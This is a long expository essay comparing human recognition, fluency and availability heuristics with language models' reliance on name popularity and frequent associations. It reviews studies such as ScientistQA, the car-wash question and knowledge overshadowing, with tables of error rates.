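| Kind of thing | Quantity compared | Pairs in which the more popular one scores higher |
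|---|---|---|
| Countries | Population | 68% |
| Stadiums | Capacity | 65% |
| Cities | Population | 63% |
| Rivers | Length | 61% |
| Universities | Students enrolled | 61% |
| Chilli peppers | Heat | 61% |
| People | Social media followers | 58% |
| Mountains | Elevation | 56% |
| Buildings | Height | 50% |
| Chemical elements | Atomic number | 24% |

A model that knew only which countries were better known could get 68% of these questions right by choosing the better-known one. The same strategy would not help with buildings, and it would do much worse than guessing with chemical elements, because the famous ones, such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen, are light. For elements, the model should choose the less well-known one instead.

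Most of these figures are lower than the recognition validities Goldstein and Gigerenzer found for people, such as .95 for the largest Indian cities. One likely reason is that the researchers chose popular entries. Fame is a better guide to size when comparing Mumbai with a small town than when comparing two cities everyone has heard of.

The natural link also complicates another of the team's results. They trained a simple statistical predictor of each model's choices, using only popularity, word association and order. For the smallest models, it was more accurate than a prediction based on the models' own numbers, which is good evidence that those models' choices often didn't follow their numbers. But the predictor can also succeed when popularity has no influence on a model's choices. On the chemical elements, it correctly predicted 75% of the choices of the two best-performing 32B models.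 A model that got every comparison right would choose the less popular element as having the higher atomic number 76% of the time, so a predictor that had learned this pattern would do about as well on that model.

### When models use what they know

Lehmann and colleagues studied when models follow the numbers they state, using questions where these numbers and surface cues favored different answers. Models followed their numbers more when the two stated quantities were far apart. This tendency was almost absent in the 1B models (a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations) but reached about 0.79 in the 32B models. The larger models were also more likely to follow surface cues when their numbers were inaccurate or changed with the question's wording.

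This is roughly how a sensible guesser would behave. Someone with only a vague idea of two rivers' lengths might reasonably choose the better-known name as the longer river, but wouldn't need to if they were confident that one was 3,000 km long and the other 300 km. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at choosing between relying on knowledge and relying on shortcuts.

The results would fit equally well if a model always combined all its evidence and never switched strategy. It would then choose by length over fame only when its length estimates differed by a lot. Measurement error could also explain part of the pattern. If a model's stated length for a river changes with the wording of the question, the length the researchers recorded may not be the one that influenced its choice, and the choice will then seem unrelated to the model's estimates.

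Models rely more on their own numbers when they reason in writing before answering. When the three Qwen3 models did this, with up to 1,024 tokens for reasoning and answer, their accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement with their own numbers rose by almost the same amount. In the balanced questions, the influence of popularity, order and word association became negligible in the 8B and 32B models, but popularity mattered about as much as before in the 1.7B model.

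The written reasoning isn't always a record of how the model decided, since some of it reads as if the model had settled on an answer and then supplied numbers to support it. In other cases reasoning produced better numbers. Asked directly, Qwen3-32B gave the height of Mount Davis, in the United States, as 2,160 metres and that of Grand Colombier, in France, as 1,686. The true heights are 979 and 1,534. When it reasoned about which was lower, it gave 1,482 and 1,547 and correctly chose Mount Davis. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from recalling facts more accurately, not only from paying more attention to them.

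### Whether models can tell which names are common

Fame can guide a model's choices only if the model represents how well known each name is. The best evidence on this comes from Mozafari and colleagues, who compared their corpus counts for 2,000 entities with popularity judgements from two OLMo models. They asked the models which of two entities was more popular, three times for each pair, and ranked the entities by the majority answers. They also asked the models to score each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000.

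The larger model's pairwise judgements matched the corpus counts slightly better than its scores did (rank correlations of .795 and .753). The gap was wider in the smaller model (.737 and .614). Comparing two names seems easier for a model than scoring one, at least for popularity.

The sample included only the most-mentioned and least-mentioned entities, which raises these correlations. Among the rarest entities alone, the larger model's correlation fell to .308 and ranged by type from .137 for people to .481 for products.

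Mozafari and colleagues also conclude that the models' judgements follow the corpus more closely than they follow Wikipedia page views. Their published correlations don't establish this. They compare the judgements with the corpus counts, and the page views with the corpus counts, but not the judgements with the page views. For places, the correlations with corpus counts are .857 for the larger model's judgements and .826 for page views. If two measures correlate with a third at *a* and *b*, their correlation with each other must lie between

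*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Here that range runs from .42 to almost 1, so the judgements could follow page views either more or less closely than they follow the corpus.

The questions were also about popularity itself, which is close to what corpus frequency measures. Judging a city's population from frequency requires a further inference. The study supports the link between the corpus and a model's judgments of fame, much as Goldstein and Gigerenzer's newspaper counts did for people, but it doesn't show how the model uses those judgments when the question is about size.

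### How the preference develops during training

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used nine types of comparison questions, on topics such as the areas of countries and the birth years of well-known people, and counted how often each name had appeared in a model's training text up to a given point. France had appeared 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, although Brazil has about 15 times the area. Across countries, mentions and area had a correlation of .62 on logarithmic scales, so frequency was a useful but unreliable guide to area.

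At each point in training, the researchers tested whether the model's choices were best explained by which name was more frequent, which came first or last in the question, or which had the higher true value. The best explanation tended to be frequency at first, then position, and finally true values. When comparing countries by area, the smaller OLMo-2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, never progressed from position to true values. The 13B model began to use true values after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32B model after about 400 billion.

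Early in training, models seem to choose the more common name without inferring size from it. At the first available snapshot of the 32B model, frequency best explained the model's answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. Asked whether China or Luxembourg is smaller, a model at this stage would tend to say China, because it has learned which names are common but not yet what the question means. The popularity effect that Lehmann and colleagues found in fully trained models is different, because it persists when half the questions ask for the smaller item.

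To test whether corpus frequency causes the early preference, Chan and colleagues trained small models (163 million parameters) on different texts. When they selected natural text so that countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker. When they also evened out the practice questions mixed into the training text, it nearly disappeared, and the models learned to compare the true values sooner. This is strong evidence that frequency causes the preference, but selecting text to balance the counts also changes its subject matter, for instance by removing articles on American politics, and that could have affected learning in other ways.

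These small models were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name. The bias shrank as they learned the task but was still present late in training.

### Closer to fluency than to recognition

The recognition heuristic works only when exactly one of the two names is familiar, but a language model's training data contains almost every name that people are likely to ask it about. Even Luxembourg, a rare name for a country, appeared 6.8 million times in the OLMo-2 corpus. In the formula for the heuristic's accuracy, this means that *n*, the number of names recognised, is close to *N*, the number of names in the test. If a model recognises 99 names out of 100, recognition can decide the answer in only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 2%.

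The fluency heuristic covers the remaining case, a difference of degree in which both names are familiar but one is more so. The evidence from models also looks graded. In the small models, accuracy depended on the ratio of the two names' frequencies, not just on which was more frequent.

The argument is weaker for rare names, because a model may not recognise every name it has met. People forget names they have seen once or twice, and a model may learn almost nothing from a name that appears a handful of times in trillions of tokens. If its internal signals distinguish such names from familiar ones, then for villages, minor officials and obscure companies it may be in much the same position as a Chicagoan who has never heard of Bottrop. Recognition could therefore be the better parallel for rare names, although fluency is the better one for the famous things that researchers have mostly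 tested.

Fluency isn't an exact parallel either. In people it is a matter of speed, but most language models do the same amount of computation for each token, however common it is. The counterpart of speed would have to be something like the strength of the model's internal response to a name, which the comparison experiments didn't measure.

Both human heuristics apply to judgements from memory. A bare question such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Rhine?" calls for such a judgement, because the prompt supplies only the names and the model has to rely on its training for the rest. A model that can search the web, or that is given the figures in its prompt, is more like a person reading a brochure. But even in a bare question, the order of the names can affect the answer, although neither heuristic uses it and it has nothing to do with what the model learned about the rivers.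 Name order was the strongest shortcut in all ten models that Lehmann and colleagues tested.

Models also don't rely on fame alone. Their own numbers affected their answers too, and in the largest models those numbers mattered more than popularity. If popularity worked as Goldstein and Gigerenzer say recognition does, it would settle every question in the balanced set, since one item is always more popular, and the numbers would make no difference.

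On a rough comparison, recognition influenced people far more than popularity influenced the models. In Hilbig and Pohl's experiment, participants chose the city they recognised 82% of the time when it was larger and 76% of the time when it was smaller, so they were right only 24% of the time in the second case. That gives a risk ratio of about 3.4, against at most about 1.25 for popularity in the models. Some of the difference must come from the cues themselves, because an unknown name contrasts more sharply with a known one than a slightly less famous name does. A fairer comparison would use pairs in which people recognised both names, one faster than the other, and would balance the questions for what they knew. It might show a much smaller difference between people and models.

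Models were generally less accurate when a question asked for the smaller item, though the gap shrank in larger models and was negligible in Qwen3-32B. McCloy and Beaman found a similar effect in people, fewer of whom consistently relied on recognition when asked which town was smaller than when asked which was larger. The two effects may have different causes, since a weak model can get such questions wrong by giving the larger item.

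### Could a model do better by knowing fewer names?

The less-is-more effect, in which people judge size better when they recognise fewer names, depends on some names being unfamiliar. If a model has seen every name in a test of well-known cities during training, its accuracy equals its knowledge validity, β, and it can't show the effect, though a model that had seen fewer of the names might.

If models show a less-is-more effect, it is therefore most likely to appear among rare names or early in training. A researcher could follow one model through training on a fixed set of towns and, at each stage, estimate how many names it treats as familiar, how often the familiar town in a pair is the larger one, and how accurate the model is when it knows both. If accuracy peaked and then fell as the last few names became familiar, the model would show the same effect as people. Nobody appears to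 have tried this. The models that Chan and colleagues studied would suit the test well because their training text is open and snapshots from different stages are available.

The effect might also appear when every name is familiar. Beaman, Smith and colleagues show in *Less-is-more effects without the recognition heuristic* that learning more can reduce accuracy even when people judge by knowledge, if they know only a limited amount about the items. This depends on particular values of recognition and knowledge validity, which may be why researchers don't see it more often. This version would fit language models better than the original, since they usually know all the names but only some of the facts.

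Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B made worse choices than some larger models despite having more accurate numbers. They made less use of those numbers, and would have chosen better by relying on them instead of on shortcuts. The two results therefore only resemble a less-is-more effect, in which having more knowledge causes worse choices.

The other result concerns the length of reasoning. Bogdan (2026) argues in *Free Energy Heuristics* that a reasoner unsure how reliable its evidence is should stop after a few good cues, much as take-the-best does. In a preregistered experiment, seven models answered 45 questions under conditions ranging from no written reasoning to no limit on it. On questions with no settled answer, such as how to allocate a single ventilator between two patients, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5). There was no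 such loss on matched questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and larger open models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

Bogdan's result supports the general idea that using less information can help. But the models had less reasoning rather than fewer familiar names, so the result isn't evidence about recognition. It also doesn't conflict with the gains the Qwen3 models made from reasoning about rivers and mountains, since those questions have definite answers.

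### Why availability tests measure something else

Many studies report that language models show the availability heuristic. Most of their tests measure the effect of an example in the prompt, which is not direct evidence that the models judge by corpus frequency.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases. In their availability test, a model estimates the probability of an outcome in a business setting, choosing from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. It then answers the same question with a recent example of that outcome added. The more its estimate rises, the higher its bias score, on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored only .13.

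Other tests follow the same pattern. In *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), the prompt mentions a friend's story about a turbulent flight that ended in an emergency landing, then asks whether flying or driving is safer. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) counts an answer as biased if it gives a high probability to a scenario that a striking example has made salient. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), an early report on GPT-3.5, also used specially written prompts to demonstrate availability and other effects.

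These tests are reasonable ways to find out whether a vivid story can sway a model, but they can't detect the influence of corpus frequency. In the test by Malberg and colleagues, the score is the difference between a model's answers with and without the added example. Whatever the model learned in training about how common the outcome is affects both answers, so most of that effect cancels out. A model could base all its probabilities on the number of newspaper articles about each outcome in its corpus and still score zero, as long as it ignored the added example.

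A change in the estimate is also not always a mistake. Suppose the model's only evidence is that 3 of 10 similar product launches failed. If the prompt then describes another failure, the observed rate rises from 30% to 36%, and a careful forecaster might raise the estimate by about that much. The test counts any increase as bias. The flight story is a better test in this respect, because one emergency landing is no reason to think driving is safer.

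*CogBias* is even less related to corpus frequency. It groups availability with other effects of how information is presented, and scores the group by whether a model's choice between two items changes when their order changes. The choice changed in 30% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. This is a serious weakness in a model that has to judge other systems' work, but it is weak evidence about ease of recall.

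The human studies of causes of death suggest a more direct test. A researcher could ask models whether strokes or car accidents kill more people, with no story in the prompt, and repeat this for many other pairs of causes. The researcher could then use corpus counts to find which cause people write about more, and official statistics to find which kills more. If the questions were balanced as Lehmann and colleagues balanced theirs, any remaining preference for the more-mentioned cause would be evidence that the model judges how common something is by how often it appears in the model's corpus.

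## When a frequent association beats a fact the model knows

Guessing from frequency is easy to defend when a model has no better information, but much harder when it can state the facts that settle a question and still gives a familiar wrong answer. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a model that was asked which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but had no link with the All-Stars. Clapton had links with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. They suggest one possible explanation is that training text connects Warner Bros. Records more strongly with Clapton, although both men recorded for the label.

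When a model names the shorter of two rivers as the longer, contradicting its own figures, those figures may be unreliable, but in this case the facts allow only one answer.

### Early evidence

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, looked for something like the availability heuristic in Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They asked for short functions that change each input and then combine the results, such as squaring two numbers and adding the squares. When they reversed the order, asking for the square of the sum, accuracy fell from 50% to 17%. Where the reversal caused errors, 75% of the outputs solved the original problem. Jones and Steinhardt assumed that programmers usually change the inputs before combining them, but they didn't count how often this happens, and they tested only twelve combinations of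 operations.

Kang and Choi found that in 38% of GPT-J's wrong answers, the model gave a word that appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. For example, it named Google as the owner of Bell Labs (5,167 shared documents) instead of Nokia (1,744). The proportion rose to 95% when the right answer never appeared with the subject, partly because almost any wrong answer then has a higher count. Kang and Choi didn't check whether GPT-J could give the right answer when asked in another way.

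In other experiments, the prompt contained everything the model needed. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, asked three models whether one statement follows from another. For example, "George Bush lived in Texas" doesn't imply "George Bush is a politician from Texas", even though the second statement is true. The models were about twice as likely to wrongly accept an inference when they already treated its conclusion as true.

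They were also 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly accept an inference when its conclusion used more common wording than its premise. This cue is often useful because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and the specific usually implies the general, as sprinting implies running. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that models still did better when the cue favored the right answer, and that extra training on inference tasks made them more sensitive to it.

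### A theory of competing associations

Hu and colleagues explain such errors as a competition between two associations. A cue in the prompt *z* calls up a task, such as recalling who developed a theory, and the task produces an answer. One cue and task, *kᵣ* and *tᵣ*, lead to the right answer *yᵣ*. A shortcut, *kₛ* and *tₛ*, leads to the wrong answer *yₛ* and is more frequent in the training text. Their main theorem gives the odds of the wrong answer against the right one:

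P(*yₛ* | *z*) / P(*yᵣ* | *z*) ≳ [*π*(*kₛ*, *tₛ*) / *π*(*kᵣ*, *tᵣ*)] × [P(*yₛ* | *z*; *kₛ*, *tₛ*) / P(*yᵣ* | *z*; *kᵣ*, *tᵣ*)] ≳ 1

The first fraction compares how often the two associations appear in training. The second compares how reliably each produces its answer once the prompt has triggered it. A shortcut is more frequent by definition, and Hu and colleagues assume it is at least as reliable. Both fractions are then at least 1, so the model favours the wrong answer.

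Suppose a prompt describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and asks whether he is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. If the association between relativity and Einstein is 50 times as frequent as the one that leads to Fermi, and both are equally reliable, the odds favor Einstein 50 to 1.

That calculation doesn't take the word "not" into account. The theorem assumes that only two cues and two tasks matter, that each association leads to its own answer, and that the prompt doesn't favour either one beyond its frequency in training. The result depends mostly on the last assumption, because without evidence from the prompt, little besides frequency is left to determine the answer.

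The proof also omits a factor that can matter. Suppose the shortcut task accounts for 50% of the occurrences of its cue, and the right task accounts for 1% of the occurrences of its own cue. Suppose also that neither cue occurs with the other's task, and that the prompt rules out all other tasks. Each cue then points to its own task with certainty, so task frequency gives neither answer an advantage. The formula still favors the shortcut by 50 to 1 because it lacks the factor that would cancel this advantage.

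A second theorem gives a lower bound on how far the model is from an ideal predictor. If the model assigns the wrong answer *γ* more probability than the right one, and the ideal predictor assigns the right answer *γ*⋆ more than the wrong one, their probability distributions differ by at least (*γ* + *γ*⋆)/2. With margins of .2 and .8, for example, the difference is at least .5. The theorem doesn't explain why the model makes the error.

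### Asking for the facts separately

Hu and colleagues built ScientistQA to test whether models make such errors when they know the facts. They picked pairs of scientists with very similar careers from the profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that broadly fits both scientists, followed by a fact that rules one out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The candidates are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein.

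In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether each scientist had won the prize. Only one had, so a model that answers both questions correctly has the information it needs to choose between them.

Error rates on the 2,925 questions ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often each model would have been wrong if it had followed its own answers about the two scientists and picked one at random when those answers favoured neither.

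| Model and setting | Wrong | Both facts right | Wrong despite both facts | Wrong if it followed its own facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, less thinking | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, more thinking | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, less thinking | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
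| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more thinking | 3.1% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.2, less thinking | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2, more thinking | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.2% | 6.8% |

The fourth column probably overstates how often models fail to use what they know. The fact questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that knows one fact and guesses the other will get both right half the time. The last column is a fairer test because it compares two ways of answering the same question, and lucky guesses count in both. In six of the eight settings, the model would have done better by following its own answers to the fact questions, so it was not making the best use of the information it had. In the other two, Claude and DeepSeek with reasoning, the model did slightly better by choosing directly.

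With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the settings produced no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.38%. The models could therefore interpret the descriptions correctly, including the word "never". They had difficulty recalling the facts and applying them at the same time.

The errors also tend to fall on the same questions. All eight settings missed the same ten, including one where they chose Frances Arnold over Jennifer Doudna. If errors were unrelated, the chance that the most accurate models from each of the four families would all miss a given question would be about 1 in 60,000. Faulty questions could explain some of the overlap, since language models both wrote and filtered them, but a shared bias in training text would have the same effect.

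Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so the bias is not towards famous names. Judged by Wikipedia page views, page length and external links, the wrong scientist was more famous in 61.3% of the questions. Claude with less thinking was wrong on 17.4% of those questions and 34.2% of the rest. Models may know more about famous people, including the facts that rule them out, and this could hide a preference for fame. But even when a model got only one of the two facts right, it chose the more famous scientist no more than half the time.

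Entity frequency therefore doesn't explain these errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that association frequency does, because a scientist's frequent association with a particular award, institution or field may outweigh the fact that rules the scientist out. They could not test this directly because the models' developers do not publish the training text.

### Everyday questions and the car wash

Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 questions about everyday decisions in which a tempting option would defeat the purpose. In one, a tester is waiting to check the brake battery on a trailer, and the owner asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. Gemini got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. The tempting options came from a database of human word associations rather than from corpus counts, so their link with training frequency is an assumption.

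The best-known question of this kind appeared on Mastodon in February 2026. Someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all said to walk. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gives similar answers from Gemini and DeepSeek, including a long explanation of why driving such a short distance is inefficient. Hu and colleagues argue that short distances usually go with walking in training text, and that this association outweighs the need to bring the car.

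A correct answer to such a question can also mislead. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model will say "drive" if it has inferred that the car must be there, but also if it tends to answer "drive" regardless. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp.

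When the requirement applied, ten models chose the action that met it 80% to 100% of the time. When it didn't apply, they still chose that action 12% to 39% of the time, compared with about 10% for human raters. Every model made this error more often than it missed a real requirement. The requirement applies in all 500 of Hu and colleagues' questions, so those questions can't reveal this error. The theory of shortcuts doesn't predict it.

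Models are still weak on questions like the car wash one, where some object has to be at the destination. In a broader test by Li and colleagues, 14 models averaged 61.5% on such questions, compared with 82% to 93% on questions with other kinds of hidden requirement.

### Whether the prompt shifts the odds

The theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the odds between the two associations. Li and colleagues measured whether it does in seven open models. They asked about the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and about a coffee shop at the same distances. For each question they calculated

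*s* = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

which is positive when the model prefers walking. If the need for the car settled the matter, *s* would be negative at every distance. If it made no difference, the results for the car wash and the coffee shop would be about the same.

In every model, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for the car wash and the coffee shop, but *s* was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. Because *s* is in natural logarithms, this difference multiplies the odds of driving by between about 7 and 24,000. Six of the seven models still preferred walking to the car wash at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly chose driving, but it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

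The assumption is therefore wrong for these models, often by a large factor. A more general version of the theorem allows the prompt to multiply or divide the weight of each association by up to *B*. A shortcut must then be more than *B*² times as frequent for the theorem to guarantee that it wins. If a prompt can shift the odds by a factor of 24,000, the shortcut has to be more than 24,000 times as frequent. This version is more plausible than the original but weaker. Nobody has counted the relevant frequencies for the car wash.

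The surrounding text can also change the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question with an instruction to reason in a structured way. With only that instruction, the model answered "drive" in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a repeat test. With the same instruction inside two longer prompts, it answered "drive" in 6 of 20 trials for one prompt and in none for the other. The model could evidently work out that the car has to be at the car wash, but whether it did depended on the prompt.

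Hu and colleagues recognise that their assumption fails when a model has often seen two cues together in training and has learned which one matters. That limits what the car-wash question can show in future, because people have discussed it widely online and newer models may have learned the answer without getting better at noticing hidden requirements.

### Testing the associations directly

Tong and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, let the question itself affect the odds. If *q* is its wording, the odds of the right answer are

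P(*yᵣ* | *q*) / P(*yₛ* | *q*) ∝ [*π*(*kᵣ*) / *π*(*kₛ*)] × [P(*q* | *kᵣ*) / P(*q* | *kₛ*)]

The second fraction compares how strongly the question's wording is tied to each association in training text. If the association leading to Stewart is half as frequent overall but four times as strongly tied to the wording, the odds are 2 to 1 for Stewart.

This is more realistic, but the formula still uses co-occurrence as its evidence. Mentioning the All-Stars makes Clapton a more likely answer whether or not the question contains the word "not". A model that relied only on such links would fail most questions of this kind, but models usually get them right. Tong and colleagues say that the logic of the question also matters, but their formula has no separate term for it.

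The first experiment used 1,066 ScientistQA questions for which Llama-3.1-8B had both facts right. The researchers blanked out keywords, such as the name of an award, by replacing the numbers that represent the word inside the model with an average. This changed the relative log-probability of the two scientists' names by about .45 per token in questions the model had answered wrong and .50 in those it had answered right. Blanking out other words changed it by .04 or less.

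They then asked the model to describe each scientist and counted how often it mentioned the keyword. For questions the model had got wrong, the keyword appeared in 41% of descriptions of the scientist whose profile it came from and 8% of descriptions of the other. For questions it had got right, the figures were 39% and 7%.

Associations were therefore about as strong behind right answers as behind wrong ones. This is the most important result for the theory, because it means a frequent association alone is not enough to produce an error. The clearest difference was in how often two keywords pushed strongly towards different scientists, which happened in 19.3% of pairs when the answer was wrong and 13.7% when it was right.

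A further test used 91 of the wrong answers in which one keyword favoured the right scientist and another favoured the wrong one. When the model answered these questions again ten times each, it was right 37.9% of the time. Blanking out the keyword that favoured the wrong scientist raised this to 52.4%, and blanking out the other lowered it to 15.4%. With both blanked out, the model was right 25.9% of the time, so removing every influential word would make it less accurate overall.

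### Changing how often a model sees an association

These experiments show that associations affect answers, but not that frequency in training creates those associations. To test that, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and further trained three existing models on 40 sentences about each person. Some sentences linked the person with one of two institutions. One person in each pair appeared more often with the first institution and the other more often with the second. When the exposure setting *d* was 0, each link appeared in 2 sentences. At *d* = 1, the stronger link appeared in 28 and the weaker one still in 2.

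The models then had to choose between the two people using biographies in the prompt. Both biographies named the same institution, so it couldn't help the models choose. The researchers measured how far the models' preference moved towards the wrong person when they changed the institution from the one linked with the right person to the one linked with the wrong person.

| Model | *d* = 0 | *d* = .25 | *d* = .5 | *d* = .75 | *d* = 1 | Slope |
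|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | .028 | .055 | .131 | .200 | .232 | .221 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | .002 | .013 | .014 | .024 | .064 | .054 |
| Ministral-3-3B | .013 | .059 | .095 | .285 | .564 | .531 |

In all three models, the effect grew with exposure in each of three training runs. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that association frequency causes the preference. The size of the effect varied tenfold across models. Going from equal to very unequal exposure multiplied the relative probability of the wrong name by about 1.7 per token in Ministral, but only about 1.06 in Llama.

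The models were small, only their last four layers received the extra training, and the results are shifts in preference rather than counts of wrong answers. Every person appeared in 40 sentences at every setting, so the experiment did not test the effect of entity frequency, although Tong and colleagues present it as a test of *π*(*k*), the overall frequency of an association. Together with the results on fame, the experiment suggests that these errors depend on how often a person appears with a particular thing rather than on how often the person appears overall.

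### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used the term "knowledge overshadowing" for a similar error, in which one condition in a question causes the model to overlook another. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, for example, a model named Kim Jong Un, matching the country but ignoring the profession.

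In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, proposed a formula for how often this happens:

*R* = *α* log(*P* / *P*₀)

*P* is the number of training statements that support the popular answer divided by the number that support the less popular one, and *α* and *P*₀ are constants fitted to data. *R* is how often the model gives the popular answer when the less popular one is correct, divided by how often it gives the popular answer when that answer is correct. Under this law, each doubling of *P* adds the same amount to *R*, so if going from 2:1 to 4:1 adds 10 percentage points, going from 4:1 to 8:1 adds another 10. Two similar formulas cover the size of the model and how much of the question consists of wording that both cases share.

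They fitted the formulas to models trained on meaningless token sequences, with ratios from 2:1 to 100:1, then used the formulas to predict error rates in models trained further on invented facts in ordinary language. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the true rate, or 4 percentage points when the true rate is 50%.

That is accurate, but the law can only hold over a limited range, because it gives a negative error rate when *P* is below *P*₀ and keeps rising after the model already gives the popular answer every time. The finding that larger models make more of these errors may also not carry over to real questions, because a large model can't use what it understands when the tokens are meaningless. When Lehmann and colleagues compared rivers and mountains, larger models were better at choosing when to rely on shortcuts.

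Zhang and colleagues also didn't ask separately whether the models knew the hidden facts, but one of their results suggests that they often did. For each possible answer *y*, they compared the full question *X* with a version *X*′ that left out the neglected word, and scored the answer by

log P(*y* | *X*) − log P(*y* | *X*′)

The method removes the preference the model would have had without the neglected word. On one part of the test, it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5%. The method adds no new facts, so the model must already have had the information needed for the extra correct answers.

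### Which people the models resemble

In the research on recognition, the students in the football experiment had good reason to keep choosing the familiar city, because its lack of a team was only weak evidence against it. In ScientistQA the contrary fact is conclusive, so the same reasoning doesn't justify the models' answers.

Oppenheimer's participants, by contrast, could set recognition aside when they already knew that a town was small. The models usually resemble these participants. When they had both facts right, they chose the right scientist in 66% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and setting. They didn't ignore the contrary fact every time, as they would have if they judged by familiarity alone, but their errors show that they didn't always deduce the answer either.

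Richter and Späth believed that people weigh recognition against other evidence, and the models are closer to doing that. In the car-wash experiment, a short enough distance could outweigh the need for the car. Weighing evidence this way is sensible when each piece is uncertain, but it is a mistake when one of the facts rules an answer out.

Some models are about as good as people at responding to such facts. In the paired questions from Li and colleagues, the share of people who chose the more demanding action was 87 percentage points higher when the requirement applied than when it didn't. For DeepSeek V4 Pro the difference was 88 points, and for the other nine models it ranged from 41 to 84. The comparison favors the human raters, because Li and colleagues had used the same ratings to select the questions. For a closer comparison, researchers could give ScientistQA to people, ask them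 about the facts separately, and count how often they choose a scientist whom their own answers rule out.

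## Checking whether a frequency guess can be trusted

A model should drop a familiar association when a known fact rules it out or when the association has no bearing on the question. Someone who has heard of only one of two Swiss towns has a fair clue to which is larger, but hardly any clue to which is nearer the centre of Switzerland. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe two steps in people's use of recognition. A person first notices whether they recognise only one of the two objects, because the recognition heuristic applies only then. They then judge whether recognition is a good enough guide to this particular question to use the heuristic.

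### Whether people evaluate the cue

The clearest evidence for the evaluation step is an experiment in which Pohl asked people about the populations of Swiss cities and their distances from the country's centre. Recognition had a validity of .86 for population but only .51, about chance, for distance. Participants chose the city they recognised 89% of the time for population and 54% of the time for distance. Assuming they guessed at random whenever they weren't following recognition, they followed it in 78% of the population questions and 8% of the distance questions.

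Part of that gap would appear even if nobody evaluated anything. Suppose a person ignores recognition and simply knows the right answer with probability *c*, whichever city it is. They will choose the recognised city in a share

*αc* + (1 − *α*)(1 − *c*)

of cases. With *c* at .7, that is 64% for population and 50% for distance. But the share can't exceed *α* when *α* is above one half, so this kind of knowledge can't produce 89% when *α* is .86. Most participants were probably using recognition for population and dropping it for distance.

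Gigerenzer and Goldstein also collected 43 experimental conditions from different studies and found a correlation of .57 between how valid recognition was and how often people followed it. This is probably because people follow recognition consistently where it works well, and some switch to another strategy where it doesn't. Studies of individual participants don't support the alternative explanation that each person follows recognition in roughly the proportion of cases in which it is right. The correlation is only rough evidence of evaluation, because it combines studies that used quite different methods and because extra knowledge raises it, as just described.

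Volz and colleagues looked for the two steps by scanning people's brains while they either answered questions such as "Have you ever heard of Modena?" or judged whether Milan or Modena has more inhabitants. Both tasks activated the precuneus, which other studies had linked to confidence in recognition. The comparison also activated the anterior frontomedian cortex, which earlier work had linked to evaluative judgements and to thinking about oneself. Gigerenzer and Goldstein suggest that this extra activity could be the evaluation step. It could also be something else, since comparing two cities differs from recognising one in many ways, and the area isn't specific to evaluating cues.

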